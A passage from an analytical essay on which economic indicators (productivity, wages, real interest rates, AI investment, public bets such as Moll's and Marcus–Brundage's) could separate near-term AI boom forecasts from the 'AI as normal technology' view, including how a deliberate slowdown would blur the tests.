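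The decade view has more published numbers, but they are too small to check against productivity data. KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank, reports that the US Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas expects 0.3. A routine revision to one quarter's productivity data can be larger than either figure. Ordinary productivity growth would be evidence against a boom, but it wouldn't show which of the modest forecasts was right.

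AI revenue distinguishes the two views less well than the table suggests. Companies need revenue of about 2 percent of GDP just to pay for the hardware they are buying, so even a fairly ordinary technology that repaid its investors could reach that level. The figure of 8 to 39 percent covers a sector defined by the big cloud companies' investment, so it isn't comparable with the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic.

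### Shenk's three indicators

Anton Shenk proposed some of these measures in a May 2026 article for AI Frontiers, arguing that governments already collect the data needed to test the forecasts. Shenk would watch wage gaps between occupations, the use of AI in regulated sectors such as health care, and research output, and judged that the evidence at the time favored the skeptics on all three. But Shenk sets no dates or thresholds, so a reader can't tell how much any result should change the odds.

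The wage test also has a deeper problem, which is that both of its outcomes can happen at once. Shenk writes that if copywriters' wages fall while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep their value, then Acemoglu is right that AI can do only easy tasks, but if wage gaps shrink across occupations faster than retraining can explain, AI is taking over harder work. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and pay for office work ends up 11.5 percent below its path without AI while other pay ends up 34 percent above it. Office pay falls by about a third relative to other pay (0.885/1.34 = 0.66). Copywriters lose and electricians gain, as Acemoglu would expect, but the gap between managers and electricians also shrinks. A better test would measure how many kinds of office work lose pay relative to manual work, and by how much.

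For regulated sectors, Shenk sensibly looks at whether adoption is speeding up rather than at its current level. But the usual surveys count a hospital as an adopter if its doctors use AI to write up their notes. A more useful measure is how often AI makes a decision that no licensed person reviews. The AI Futures Project disputes that safety worries will delay such use for decades, and argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that advanced AI will not be slow to spread. Data on unreviewed decisions would test that claim directly.

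Shenk's measures of research include patents per dollar of research spending, the time from the start of a project to its first patent filing, and the success rate of clinical trials. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that US research productivity halves every 13 years, or falls about 5 percent a year. A lasting rise would therefore be a striking break from that trend. AI can write patent applications, so the number of patents could rise without any more inventions. Trial success rates are harder to inflate, but trials take years, so the results will come too late to test a two-year forecast.

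### Which figures move first, and which mislead

If AI is about to disrupt the economy, the earliest signs should appear in how people use it. The share of work done with AI and the share of that work that nobody checks can change within months. Revenue from AI follows closely, because companies pay for AI as they use it. Hiring and pay in exposed occupations come next, with pay changing before hiring if Imas is right. Productivity follows once firms have reorganized, and then labor's share of income. Research output and total factor productivity come last, partly because the data take so long to collect.

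AI use is the earliest sign of economic disruption but also the weakest evidence of it, since firms can use AI heavily without producing much more. It makes sense to treat it as an early warning and wait for data on productivity, jobs and income before concluding that the near-term view was right.

Three popular figures hardly separate the views at all:

- **Benchmark scores.** Both camps expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, so high scores are about equally likely under either view.
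- **Layoffs blamed on AI.** The monthly count plunged between May and October 2026, while the technology improved.
- **Single quarters.** If the near-term view gives a 90 percent chance of at least one quarter above 4 percent by the end of 2027, and the decade view gives 50 percent, seeing one doesn't even double the odds.

### What interest rates say about expected growth

Markets also make forecasts, since investors lose money if they misjudge the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the most useful one is the long-term real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and that pushes interest rates up. People who expect AI to wipe out humanity have no reason to save either, so that fear raises rates too.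 In the simplest model:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another, and is different from the σ in the growth models. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *σ* is 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

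Chow and colleagues support this with the yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates came before faster growth. When they first made the argument in an online post, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

Real rates have since risen. The ten-year real rate was 2.95 percent on December 3, 2026 (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). On December 2, it was 1.06 percentage points higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

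As a rough calculation, suppose the real rate would be 2 percent without a boom, and a boom would bring two ordinary years followed by eight years of 15 percent growth. With the values above, the ten-year rate would be about 13 percent if investors were certain of the boom, 3.4 percent if they gave it a 20 percent chance, and 2.7 percent if they gave it a 10 percent chance. Today's rate would match a chance of about one in seven. Investors therefore don't seem to think a boom by 2029 is likely, but the rate alone can't show that they dismiss it.

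The rise in long-term interest rates over the past year probably has more to do with the Federal Reserve than with AI. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year rates since February was in real rates, so higher expected inflation isn't the main cause. *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in three models, higher expected short-term rates account for much of the year's increase. Consumer prices rose 4.1 percent in the year to October, which gives the Fed a reason to raise short-term rates. Ordinary two-year yields rose 1.34 percentage points over the year, compared with 0.96 for ten-year yields. If investors had begun to expect a boom from 2029, the ten-year yields should have risen more.

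A real rate of 3 percent isn't extraordinary either. Klein (2026) points out that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a higher starting level than in the current boom.

### Why the interest-rate argument may fail

The evidence that is hardest for Chow and colleagues to explain comes from bond yields around the release of new AI models. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted that general AI would arrive sooner.

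The asset manager PIMCO found the same pattern in the real rate that investors expect for the five years starting five years from now. That rate rose about one percentage point after January 2023, but it fell by about one point in total over the 43 days with major releases.

In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Economists have suggested other causes. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, and the gains from AI may go to rich people, who save much of their income. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue and make government bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. If any of these effects is large, a low real rate is weaker evidence against a coming boom than Chow and colleagues' formula implies.

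Theory also allows for exceptions. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about future growth lowers real rates, because people save in case things go badly. New goods could also keep people eager for more money even after they become rich. But Maresca (2025) finds that expecting transformative AI could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough, even though households accept lower returns on capital because wealth will be so valuable later.

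### What investment and share prices can reveal

AI companies' spending suggests much higher expectations. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that the five largest spenders will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027, or 3.4 percent of US GDP. They assume that companies invest only what they expect to earn back, and calculate that the spending makes sense if the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive. That productivity gain alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, a little over one point a year.

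Wachter and Wachter's most optimistic scenario adds 58 points by 2030, but it depends on further jumps in productivity. They give each jump a 50 percent chance in each of two years, an assumption that represents maximum uncertainty rather than a measured probability. Interest rates might also be a poor signal of expected growth. In their model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because the growth is so uncertain.

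Spending shows what managers believe, or what they fear their rivals will do. A company may build too many data centers because its managers would rather waste money than lose the market.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. If *σ* is 1, the two effects cancel for the stock market as a whole, and if it is lower, faster expected growth makes shares cheaper relative to current profits. Fear of a catastrophe also lowers share prices. A rise in AI companies' share prices can show that investors expect those companies to earn more, but the extra profit may come from other firms or from workers and add little to GDP. If many companies competed to sell cheap AI, customers would be richer but returns on AI shares would be disappointing. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak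 evidence about the decade view.

### Moll's bet on explosive growth

In August 2026, Moll and the investor side of an argument on X agreed to bet on US growth through the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms.

| | Fast growth | No fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Wins if | real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak in some quarter by the end of 2033 | that never happens |
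| Bettors | William MacAskill ($10,000), Samuel Albanie ($25,000), Tom Cohen ($25,000) | Benjamin Moll ($40,000), Andrew Ho ($200,000) |
| Total stake | $60,000 | $240,000 |

The previous peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation.

At these odds, the fast-growth side should accept if it thinks the chance is above 20 percent, and the other side should accept if it thinks the chance is below that. The 20 percent is not a forecast by either side. The fast-growth side may also need better odds than its beliefs alone imply, because it collects only if the world has changed in a way that probably makes the bettors rich already. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement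 genuine.

The bet tests whether growth becomes explosive within about seven years, which is a different claim from the near-term view. A 20 percent chance spread evenly over the period would be about 3 percent a year, or 6 percent by late 2028. Moll could also win while being wrong about a great deal, since growth of 12 percent a year and unemployment of 15 percent would satisfy Amodei's forecast but still lose the bet for MacAskill. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, with GDP growth of 15.4 percent, might only just qualify once population growth is subtracted. Under the terms, results between 14.5 and 15.5 percent are close calls and are settled only after the government's third estimate.

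### Marcus and Brundage's bet on capabilities

Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his skepticism about generative AI, made a bet on December 30, 2024, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage should accept those odds only if he is at least 91 percent confident of winning (20,000/22,000).

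The tasks fall into three levels:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn a new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description.
- **The most capable people:** write a Pulitzer-caliber book, write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, make a Nobel-caliber discovery, and turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

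A panel of judges decides, and may allow around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. Even if AI did all six of the easier tasks, it would still need to do two of the last four. AI's recent success in mathematics makes the proof task seem the most achievable of those four, but it would also have to produce a great book, screenplay or discovery with little or no human help.

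This bet, like Kurzweil's with Kapor, is purely about what AI can do. Brundage could win while most firms still used AI only for minor tasks, or lose because no AI can write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, even if AI had taken over most accounting. A bet on jobs, pay or productivity that ended in 2028 would be a better test of the near-term view.

### What the two camps agreed on in 2025

In July 2025, authors of *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and couldn't find any. They described what they had in common that November. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreed on several points that bear on timing:

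- AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper.
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal.
- AI could beat experts on all the benchmarks that leading companies then reported by 2027 or 2028.
- AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably by the end of 2029.
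- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and the world in early 2029 will look basically as it did in 2025.

Under the agreement, a quiet economy until 2029 could not show which camp was right. But the *AI 2027* camp accepted the last point "only barely", and the AI Futures Project now puts the odds of AI about that capable arriving before 2028 at roughly even. If Narayanan and Kapoor still stand by the joint article, the camps now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find in 2025, and two years of data could help settle it.

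One of the shared predictions already looks doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues expected that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but in 2026 it solved famous problems in mathematics. They could reply that mathematics isn't an experimental science or that people guided some of the work. A forecast of "independent" discovery needs to specify how much human help is allowed.

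Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about what happens after a laboratory breakthrough. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system that would identify when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They regard those thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for real-world effects, so the most informative evidence would come after agents cross one. If hospitals or law firms then changed within months, that would be strong evidence against their thesis.

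### How a deliberate slowdown would blur the tests

All of these tests become harder to interpret if companies or governments slow AI down. If there is a 40 percent chance of a slowdown that would cut the near-term view's probability of fast productivity growth from 50 percent to 10 percent, its overall probability falls to 34 percent (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10). A year without fast growth then lowers someone's belief in the near-term view from 33 percent to 26 percent, instead of to 21 percent. If a slowdown happens, the same result lowers that belief only to 32 percent, so the test does almost nothing to separate the two views.

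Neither bet makes an exception for a slowdown in AI development. If governments stopped the development of stronger AI in 2027, Moll would probably win, even if explosive growth had been on its way, and Marcus might win for the same reason. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating in advance what counts as a slowdown and how likely their predictions are with and without one. Otherwise, believers in fast disruption could blame any missed forecast on a few delayed releases.

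Firms could keep adopting existing AI even if progress in the models slowed, so productivity would still provide a useful test. If productivity growth kept rising for years while the models stayed the same, slow adoption must have been holding back much of the gain, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. If it soon leveled off, the more likely cause would be the limits of the models.
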